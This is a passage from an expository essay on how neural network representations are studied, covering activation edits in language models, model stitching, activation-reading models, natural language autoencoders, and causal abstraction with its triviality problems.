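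The 98 per cent figure for countries also calls for caution. In 77 per cent of those questions, the capital was readable at the last word no later than the country, as one would expect if the model had memorised the link between city and capital. If so, the model may have made little use of the country until the edit supplied a new one at four times the strength of the old. As with Othello-GPT late in the game, the edit shows that the later layers can use the information, but not how much they relied on it before the edit.

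Zahedi and colleagues tested one model and one form of question, with single-token names. Their success rates cover only the questions the model had already answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 for US cities and 30 of 51 for the rest.

### One edit and several receivers

Much larger models give similar results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that used the same lens on newer versions of Claude. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 after the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for four questions. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country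 for each kind of question, a single edit should have changed at most one answer.

The same report describes information that some parts of a model use and others don't. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the text in Spanish must get the language from somewhere else. So whether the model uses this state may depend on the task, which a researcher has to specify.

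The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, says the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. In its basic form, the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. A state may therefore exist even if the lens doesn't find it.

A module's use of information can also depend on whether the model has another source for it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model read where several objects were and how two swaps had moved them. The researchers then replaced one of the model's internal states with the state from a story with a different first swap. They took 40 stories in which this had changed the model's immediate answer, and let the model reason in writing before answering. The model went back to the starting positions and applied both swaps again, which undid the effect of the edit.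 The replaced state determined the answer only when the model didn't reread the story.

### What a successful edit establishes

When the model outputs "Sacramento" after the Texas edit but not after random edits of the same size, the experimenter has found a causal mediator with a predictable effect. The effect is also quite specific, since damaging the activation might have produced any wrong answer, but this edit produced California's capital. Copying the whole activation from the Oakland question, which is an interchange intervention, had the same result about as often.

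Krakauer and Ramsey's argument about brain area MT applies to neural networks with little change. A causal account can record that one pattern makes "Austin" more likely and another makes "Sacramento" more likely, without saying that either pattern stands for a state. They would still ask for evidence that the receiving module uses the information, and the experiment with France and China comes closest to providing it. The network used the same pattern in a different way for each of four questions, and each answer was right for China. A refrigerator switch has no comparable range of uses. A sceptic can still call this one cause with several effects, but would have to explain why the effects are all facts about the same country.

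Prediction alone does not favour representation over dynamics, since Beer also predicted the effects of an intervention on his agent without assigning content to anything. Someone who explains networks through their weights would add that the Dallas experiments don't show how the weights turn Texas and "capital" into Austin. This is a fair objection to the evidence, but it doesn't count against the internal state for Texas, which an explanation through weights would probably have to include, even if it called that state something else.

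Some realists think this kind of evidence is already enough. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Only the bridge produces the feature's strongest responses, and amplifying it makes the model mention the bridge when answering unrelated questions. They take sensitivity, specificity and causal effect together as evidence that the model has something that works like a concept. The Texas state meets the same standard reasonably well, since a control state from another question was seldom readable in its place.

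Harding's test for misrepresentation also requires that correcting a wrong internal state improves the output. Li and colleagues did the reverse. They made the internal board false, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the false board, even if the real board didn't allow them. This shows how a false internal state can lead to an error, but the experimenters had introduced the false state themselves. Zahedi and colleagues made their edits only on questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Most of the questions it got wrong wouldn't have been useful for this test, because Gemma tended to give the right state, such as "Florida" for Tampa, instead of going on to the capital. A better test would use a city that the model assigns to the wrong state, and check whether correcting the state also corrects the capital.

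On Egan's view, an explanation needs only to identify a vehicle and what it does, and the experiments already do this. "Texas" is a convenient gloss that connects the result with our interest in geography. For Williams and colleagues, it is a further question what gives a vehicle its particular content, and the edits answer it only partly. If we had only the Dallas question, the pattern could stand for Texas or just for "the place whose capital is Austin". The experiment with France and China rules out such a narrow reading for countries, because the same edit also changed the model's answers about currency and continent. But it doesn't settle whether the pattern stands for the country or for the word "France" and what people tend to write about it, since the model should answer "Beijing" on either reading.

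## Whether the signal can be read apart from the module that receives it

In the experiment with France and China, several parts of Claude used the same internal pattern, but those parts had all trained together, so the pattern might be readable only by them. Brooks thought the numbers in his robots were like this, since nobody could interpret one without looking at both the machine that sent it and the machine that received it. One can test whether a signal is readable more widely by giving it to a reader that didn't train with the sender.

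If the signal has a meaning of its own, a reader other than the original receiver should be able to use it after at most a simple translation. If only the original receiver can use it, calling it a representation adds little to a description of how the two modules work together. Some translation is reasonable because two networks may keep the same information in differently arranged units, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. But the translation mustn't do the reader's work. For example, a translation that turns a photograph's pixels into the word "dog" is already classifying the image.

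### Joining two networks

Model stitching applies this test to whole networks:

1. Train two networks separately and cut each of them at some layer.
2. Keep the front of one network (the sender) and the back of the other (the receiver), and freeze their weights.
3. Put a small new layer, the stitch, between them, and train only this layer on labelled examples.
4. Measure the joined network's error on new examples.

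The *stitching penalty* is the joined network's error minus the error of the receiver's original network. If the original network gets 7 per cent of images wrong and the joined one gets 9 per cent wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The stitch has to be simple. An image network's activation is usually a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. The usual stitch computes each new channel as a weighted sum of the old channels at the same position, so it can reorder and mix channels but can't compare one part of the image with another.

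Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their receiver was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with an error of 43 per cent. When they replaced its early layers with those of another network, without translation, the error rose above 99 per cent. A stitch after the first layer brought it back to 43 per cent. With a stitch after the fifth layer, the error was 50 per cent if the sender had trained on the same photographs, and 65 per cent if it had trained to recognise places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic code for images and later layers are more specific to a task.

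Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found even closer agreement. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights and training images, stitching them at any layer added at most about 3 points of error. The added error reached about 5 points when one network had trained on labelled images and the other had learned all but its last layer without labels. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. To check that the stitch wasn't learning the task by itself, the team also used an untrained network as the sender. The added error was then high, especially at later layers.

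Bansal and colleagues took these results to support what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name refers to Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike.

### Colour, shape and noise

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign in *Model Stitching* that stitching might measure something else. They stitched a late layer of one small network into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suggested that the stitch produced activations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but led to similar outputs.

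Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks trained to use different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name the digit while the colours varied at random, and another learned to name the colour while the digits varied. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same colour. At every layer they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks had compatible representations, even though one sorts by colour and the other by shape.

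The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a sender trained on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch on plain patches, so the inputs contained no digits whose shape the sender could pass on. The receiver scored 99 per cent on the grey digits, and the joined network scored 100 per cent on the patches.

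They then replaced the sender with random vectors, grouped into one cluster for each category, and stitched these into a network trained on the 1,000 categories of photographs. That network's accuracy on photographs was 76 per cent. With the random vectors, the joined network scored about 4 per cent when the stitch came before the second block of layers, 97 per cent before the third, and 100 per cent from the fourth onwards. In another test, the front of a photograph network fed the back of a network that identifies birds from their songs. When joined at the last possible point, the pair sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88 per cent accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78 per cent on birdsong.

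These later tests depart from normal practice because the stitch trains on a task the receiver never learned. The first experiment with colour and shape follows normal practice, and it alone shows that a low penalty can't establish shared information. The later tests help explain why. If the sender puts each category in its own cluster, the stitch only has to map each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise clusters out until they overlapped, accuracy fell. The untrained network that Bansal and colleagues used as a control doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't sort images into clean clusters.

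The stitch can even determine which digit a signal stands for in the receiver. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit-recognition network to itself and trained the stitch with every label shifted up by one, so that the sender's activation for a 0 made the receiver output "1". This worked well, especially at later layers. With ten categories, the stitch only has to map ten signals to ten others, and such a mapping exists for any two sets of ten signals.

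A better test would train the stitch on only some of the digits, such as 0 to 7. If the receiver then correctly identified 8s and 9s as well, the stitch could not have memorised those two pairings, so the arrangement of the sender's activations would have to match the arrangement the receiver uses. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a different repair. It attributes the misleading results to stitching's failure to account for which changes in the input each network is insensitive to. For example, changing the digit affects the digit network's answer but not the colour network's.

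A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the two networks may have nothing in common or training may not have found a good translation between them.

### Readers that answer in words

Another approach is to train one language model to describe the activations of another, the target. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the first model a question containing placeholder words and adds the target's activations at those positions. It trains the first model on about a million examples, such as questions about the target's instructions or about which words came next.

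The danger is that the reader supplies the answer itself. If the target has just read "the United States" and the reader answers "dollar" to a question about currency, the reader may have recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier readers for this with several controls in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

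The researchers first gave a model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama, this model answered 64 per cent of questions correctly, the same as the best reader, and with Ministral it answered 68 per cent, against the reader's 61. Those questions therefore couldn't show that the reader had learned anything from the activations beyond the text. The researchers then taught the target made-up facts about the favourite foods and games of invented people, which the reader had never seen. The reader got none of these right. Finally, they taught the made-up facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have found nothing to report, but this one gave the made-up answer to between 12 and 45 per cent of questions, depending on the topic.

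Karvonen and colleagues got better results with more varied training. They taught target models facts about 100 fictional people, shuffling the attributes so that nobody could guess them from the names. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name. The oracle had never trained on these facts, or on any model that knew them, yet it named the right attribute about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader was right about 5 per cent of the time for the open models. In another test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method using the model's internals. These rates are low, but the oracle can't have supplied all the answers itself.

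However, the oracle is hardly an independent reader. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), it is normally the same chat model as the target, differing only in small added adapters. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79 per cent to zero, and on the other five topics it was at most 20 per cent. Better training might improve this, but so far there is only weak evidence that a different kind of model can put these activations into words.

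### Turning an activation into text and back

If an activation could be put into ordinary English without losing much, people could read it too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One learned to turn an activation into text, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

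This training doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean. The two copies could have developed a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of the points or the choice of synonyms. So the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change made the rebuilt activation only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a private code.

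They also tested whether the target model uses what the text describes. Claude was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude's line then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

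Even so, the texts contain many false statements, though their broad themes were more reliable than their details. For a passage on Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. The text could therefore identify the activation without explaining what it represents.

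Researchers have therefore started to check the individual claims in these texts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also corrects the reconstruction score for chance:

corrected score = (similarity to the right activation − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The chance level is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and originals other than their own. If a rebuilt activation has a similarity of 0.8 to its original and the chance level is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.6.

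More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, the texts become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the texts reveal, for example, that a model has invented something. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.

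### Passing activations straight to another model

A second model can also use the activations in its own computation, with no text in between. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li paused one model partway through its computation, combined its activation with one from another model, and let it continue. This improved results by up to 27 per cent over having the models exchange text, and used less than a quarter of the computation.

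Better answers don't show that the second model used what the first one sent, though. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, devised a simple control, which is to replace the message with one the sender produced for an unrelated question. They distinguish two quantities:

system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with another question's message

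Cache-to-Cache uses a trained connection to merge the sender's internal states into the receiver's. On a set of science questions, this raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 points, but the pairing gain, the advantage of the right messages over the wrong ones, was only 0.42 points. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose by 12.29 points, and the wrong messages did slightly better than the right ones. Training the connection evidently helped the receiver almost regardless of the message.

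This control also addresses the worry that something can be portable without having content. Nobody thinks a car battery represents anything, yet it will start many different cars, with an adapter if necessary. But a battery from any other car would do just as well. If a message has content about a particular question, replacing it with a message about something else should make a difference.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that passes their own control. It sends the receiver the internal states that form while the sender drafts an answer. A pair of linear maps at each connected layer translates these states for the receiver, and the weights of both models stay fixed. With a sender of 8 billion parameters and a receiver of half a billion, accuracy on the general knowledge test was 78.04 per cent with the right message, 36.40 with the wrong one and 37.45 with none. When they used a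 smaller sender and sent its states from reading the question instead of drafting the answer, the advantage of the right message over the wrong one almost vanished.

The result is quite strong evidence against Brooks's claim as a general rule. The sender's weights never changed, so its states can't have been tailored to this receiver. Communication also worked between different model families, with a Llama sender and a Qwen receiver. The multiple-choice training questions were about science, so the system couldn't have memorised a set of translations for the general knowledge test.

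However, the message may contain little more than the sender's answer, since the sender ends its draft by naming an option. A better test splits the evidence for a question at random between the two models, so each has facts the other lacks. On one such set of questions, the receiver scored 32.28 per cent alone and the sender 35.21. The receiver's score rose to 42.48 with the right message and fell to 15.05 with the wrong one. The receiver must have combined something in the message with its own evidence. Still, Wu and colleagues had to train the connection separately for each pair of models, so they haven't found a single code that works for every model.

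### Whether models converge on one representation

*The Bicameral Model* (2026), which couples the internal states of two language models as they write, cites the Platonic representation hypothesis as a reason to expect such translations to work. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one trains on text and another on pictures. Their explanation is that all these models are approximating the same underlying reality.

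The main evidence compares relations among activations, because the units in two models may not correspond. Suppose an image model gives images of a cat and a dog a similarity of 0.8, and images of a cat and a truck a similarity of 0.1. If a language model gives the captions for those pairs similarities of 0.7 and 0.2, the two models are well aligned on these examples. Huh and colleagues found that this alignment, called kernel alignment, was greater for larger and better models. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that kernel alignment can limit the error after stitching.

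Later studies suggest the finding is more limited. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity holds only for a measure of whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that alignment weakens if the models must also agree closely on how similar those neighbours are. Larger models are also more likely to appear similar by chance. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), much of the alignment disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

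The result also depends on which translations count as simple. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a proof by Kornblith and colleagues about similarity measures that ignore every reversible linear translation. These measures give every pair of models the same score if each model has at least as many units as there are test inputs and no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. With 500 pictures and 1,000 units, for example, a linear translation could turn one model's activations into the other's exactly, whatever either model had learned. The paper concludes that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true without first specifying which differences to ignore.

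In their July 2026 critique, Landau and Keren object that even perfect alignment wouldn't establish what the models represent. Suppose one network identifies birds by song and another by plumage, and species with similar songs also look alike. The two networks would then have the same pattern of similarities, although one responds to sounds and the other to feathers. That pattern would fit equally well with saying that both represent the species, which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Landau and Keren think a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to specify what the activations do in a particular task and how later parts of the system use them.

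Their objection is right, but it doesn't rule out the more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on similar statistics of their data. That would be enough to explain why simple translations between models sometimes work. Smith and colleagues doubt that even a successful translation needs such an explanation, since nobody would say that photographs, birdsong and random clusters share a view of reality. But they acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on similarity rather than stitching.

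Adding more readers may not settle what a pattern represents either, if they all learned from the same kind of data. A second language model that received Gemma's pattern for Texas and answered "Austin" could be using it as a sign of the place or of the word "Texas", just as Gemma could. A reader trained on satellite photographs would be more informative. If researchers fitted the translation between the two models using the other 49 states, and the reader then identified Texas from Gemma's pattern, the pattern would have to carry information about the place as well as the word.

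## Whether a mapping from network to algorithm could have failed

A stitch could join a colour network to a digit network because the stitch did part of the computation. A mapping from a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm could do the same. Someone might claim that Gemma names the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, by identifying the state and then looking up its capital. This claim needs a mapping that specifies which activations hold the intermediate variable, the state. If researchers could find a suitable mapping for every procedure, we would learn nothing about Gemma from finding one for this procedure.

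The theory of causal abstraction provides an exact test of whether a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a complicated network. An algorithm can fail this test even if it always produces the same outputs as the network.

### Comparing two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two diamonds are therefore like two smiling faces, but not like a smiling face beside a frowning one.

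An obvious algorithm for this makes three comparisons. The four objects, A₁ to A₄, are each coded as 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer C is 1, for "alike", if B₁ equals B₂.

Written this way, the algorithm is a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, if the second pair matches, setting B₁ to 0 makes the answer "not alike", whatever the first pair looks like.

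Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network that solves the puzzle. It takes in four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has four units in its first layer. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The second layer combines the two pairs, and the last step gives the output y:

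k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The output is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "alike".

To claim that this network carries out the three-comparison algorithm, we have to say where each variable is. The proposed alignment matches B₁ with h₁ and h₂, where B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. It matches B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

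An interchange intervention tests the alignment. We run the network on one input, the *base*, but set the units for B₁ to the values they take on another input, the *source*. We make the same change to B₁ in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

| | Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | Source: 0, 1, 0, 0 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
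| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | not alike | not alike | alike |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | not alike | not alike | alike |

The network answers "not alike" to each input alone, and the algorithm correctly predicts that the swap will change this answer to "alike". The prediction would have failed if we had matched B₁ with h₁ alone, because the swap would have replaced a 0 with a 0 and the network's answer would have stayed "not alike".

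In general, the alignment has to satisfy this equation for every intervention *i* in some specified set:

τ(result of the network after *i*) = result of the algorithm after ω(*i*)

τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

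In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) checked a larger hand-built network that compares three kinds of shape. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one comparison, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for swapping both. The network's output matched the algorithm's every time. When some outputs don't match, researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

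### Training the map

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. When Geiger's group looked for the two comparisons in a network that had learned the puzzle, they found no sets of units that matched them, but they found both after rotating the space of activations.

Suppose a variable depends on the sum of two units' activations, so neither unit encodes it alone. After a suitable rotation, one axis tracks the sum and the other tracks the difference. If the base activations are 3 and 1 and the source activations are 5 and 5, replacing only the base's sum with the source's gives 6 and 4, which have the source's sum of 10 and the base's difference of 2.

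Researchers usually don't know the right rotation in advance, so they train one. The method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network's weights alone and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. Apply the alignment map, which turns each activation into a list of new coordinates.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source to the base.
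4. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation with the edited activation.
5. Adjust the map so that the network's output comes closer to the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The last step trains the map to pass the test. Whether the test can still fail depends on which maps the researcher allows.

### A circuit without the second comparison

Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit to show how much a translation can hide. Its variable D₁, like B₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output C copies D₂. If the objects are coded as 0 or 1, D₂ could do this by checking whether the number of 1s is even, without comparing any pair. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, and nothing in it uses D₁.

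Yet a simple translation turns this circuit into the three-comparison algorithm. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", the second pair must match too, and similar reasoning covers the other cases. B₂ therefore has the right value for every input. The translation also loses no information, since checking whether B₁ and B₂ are equal recovers D₂.

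The original algorithm and the second circuit differ in what an intervention on B₁ involves. In the algorithm, it means fixing one variable. In the circuit, fixing D₁ at 0 has no effect on the output. To get the result the algorithm predicts, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with "A₃ differs from A₄". For the base input 1, 1, 1, 0, the new rule changes the answer to "alike", as predicted. But the experimenter has added a comparison of the second pair, which the circuit never made.

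In this formal example of relabelling, "B₂" names a real pattern in the circuit's values, but no part of the circuit responds to it. The pattern seems to matter only because the experimenter's edits add new machinery.

Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. The translated interventions give perfect control over the output, and one can change B₁ without changing B₂. If explaining the circuit only requires predicting the results of such interventions, they see nothing wrong with this explanation. We may still feel that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, and they attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations, which require more than control. Their use of "implement" is reasonable, but it means that showing a network implements an algorithm isn't enough to show that the algorithm explains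 what the network does.

### Triviality arguments

Long before anyone applied a similar argument to neural networks, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a simple view of computation, almost any object carries out almost any program. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, and a traffic-light program goes through red, green, amber and red. If implementing a program only requires a mapping from the object's states to the program's, we can pair the rock's first state with red, its second with green and so on, and the rock has run the program. Brooks makes a related argument when he complains that an observer can always find something for a robot's wires to encode.

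The usual reply is that a mapping must also be right about what *would* have happened under other conditions. A real traffic light might change early if a pedestrian presses a button, but nothing about the rock corresponds to the button. David Chalmers developed a strict version of this reply, in which the program's state has several parts and the object must have parts with matching causal relations. Causal abstraction makes the same requirement precise, so it might seem to rule out such trivial mappings.

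Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it doesn't, if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem covers interventions that use only values the network can reach from real inputs, directly or through earlier swaps, which are the ones researchers normally test. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. All finite strings of text meet this condition.
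- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network.

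The proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can encode all the information about an input in every one of its new coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates then identify both the base and the source, which is enough to determine the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network produce that output, and the reversed map can send the swapped coordinates to it. In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's outputs, and the network only produces the output that the map has selected.

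The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, ignoring rounding. They also gave a small trained network 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail for a language model with a large vocabulary, though this seems to be rare in practice.

The last assumption makes the theorem narrower than Putnam's and Searle's argument. Under the theorem, a network that adds correctly would implement every method of adding, but this doesn't imply that it plays chess. The theorem is still a problem for interpretability, because a researcher who asks how a network adds wants to know which method it uses.

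### Alignments with untrained networks

Proving that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned single units to variables, the second allowed a rotation or reflection of the activations, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can apply complicated non-linear functions.

The first experiment used the puzzle about pairs and a three-layer network with 16 units in each layer. Accuracy for the three-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the separate comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network.

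The team then repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps were still over 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

One algorithm, which stored the first object itself rather than the result of a comparison, did fail. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. But the failure probably reflects the maps more than the network. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99 per cent on those examples, so the network did contain the information. With the full training set of 1.28 million examples, the map never got above 55 per cent, probably because it wasn't large enough for such a complicated function. A failed alignment is therefore evidence against an algorithm only if the map could have found an alignment had one existed.

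The results for language models were more striking. Pythia models read short texts about two people and had to predict a name. In one text, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango in a bar, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other person. If the model implements this algorithm, swapping in the value from a text in which the first person gives something should change its answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

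Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, later learned the task. For the two smaller models, the alignment was less accurate after training than before. An eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with the largest model almost perfectly from the start of training, even though that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

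These experiments go beyond the theorem because the untrained models don't solve the task, so the alignments can't describe how those models identify the right person. The maps must have supplied the missing computation, much as the rival circuit needed a new rule for D₂.

### Linear maps only

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments shows how much this can help. The task involves three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R mean that the first, second and third pairs match. Two algorithms give the same answer for every input:

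(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The first algorithm stores the results of the two "ands", and the second stores Q and the result of "P or R". Only interventions can distinguish the two algorithms. If no pair matches, setting just one of the first algorithm's stored results to true makes the answer true, but doing the same in the second algorithm leaves the answer false, because both of its stored results have to be true.

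Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, so they knew the right answer in advance. In the second layer, linear maps fitted the right algorithm perfectly, but the wrong one reached only about 75 per cent accuracy in networks trained on the first algorithm and about 65 per cent in those trained on the second. The linear test could therefore fail. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly.

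There is also a good reason to prefer linear maps. The next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. The same reasoning supports using linear probes.

However, the restriction assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction, so a linear map can't separate symbols from positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained language model. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss one if it existed, but allowing every map would let them find one even if it didn't, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues'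 title.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. It begins with a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". If someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but isn't connected to anything later, the model behaves exactly as before, so gender has no influence on whether it writes "is" or "are".

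A linear map can nevertheless make gender appear to control the verb. Let g be the gender unit, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the value along the model's direction for number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1. Consider a map with coordinates g and n − g.

For "The man next to the counter", the coordinates are −1 and 0. If we swap in the gender from a sentence about a woman, the first coordinate becomes 1 and the second stays at 0. Reversing the map then gives n = 1, and the model continues with "are". The model still ignores gender, but its output changes because the map connects gender to number.

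The 2026 paper calls the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, even if the model never connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can link the two directions whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

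They then found the gender feature in a real model, Pythia-1b, without adding a unit. Their map first rotated the activations and then applied a linear function to just two coordinates. Rotation alone had some effect on the verb but was less successful.

An ordinary check would show that this algorithm doesn't match the unedited model, because the algorithm continues sentences about a woman with "are" and the model continues them with "is". A more worrying algorithm would give the right answers, and a researcher might reasonably believe that the model implements it.

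The team found such a case in two-digit addition. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might do the same. If so, replacing the model's carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using pure rotations had found no carry variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one, and swapping its value changed the answers as predicted.

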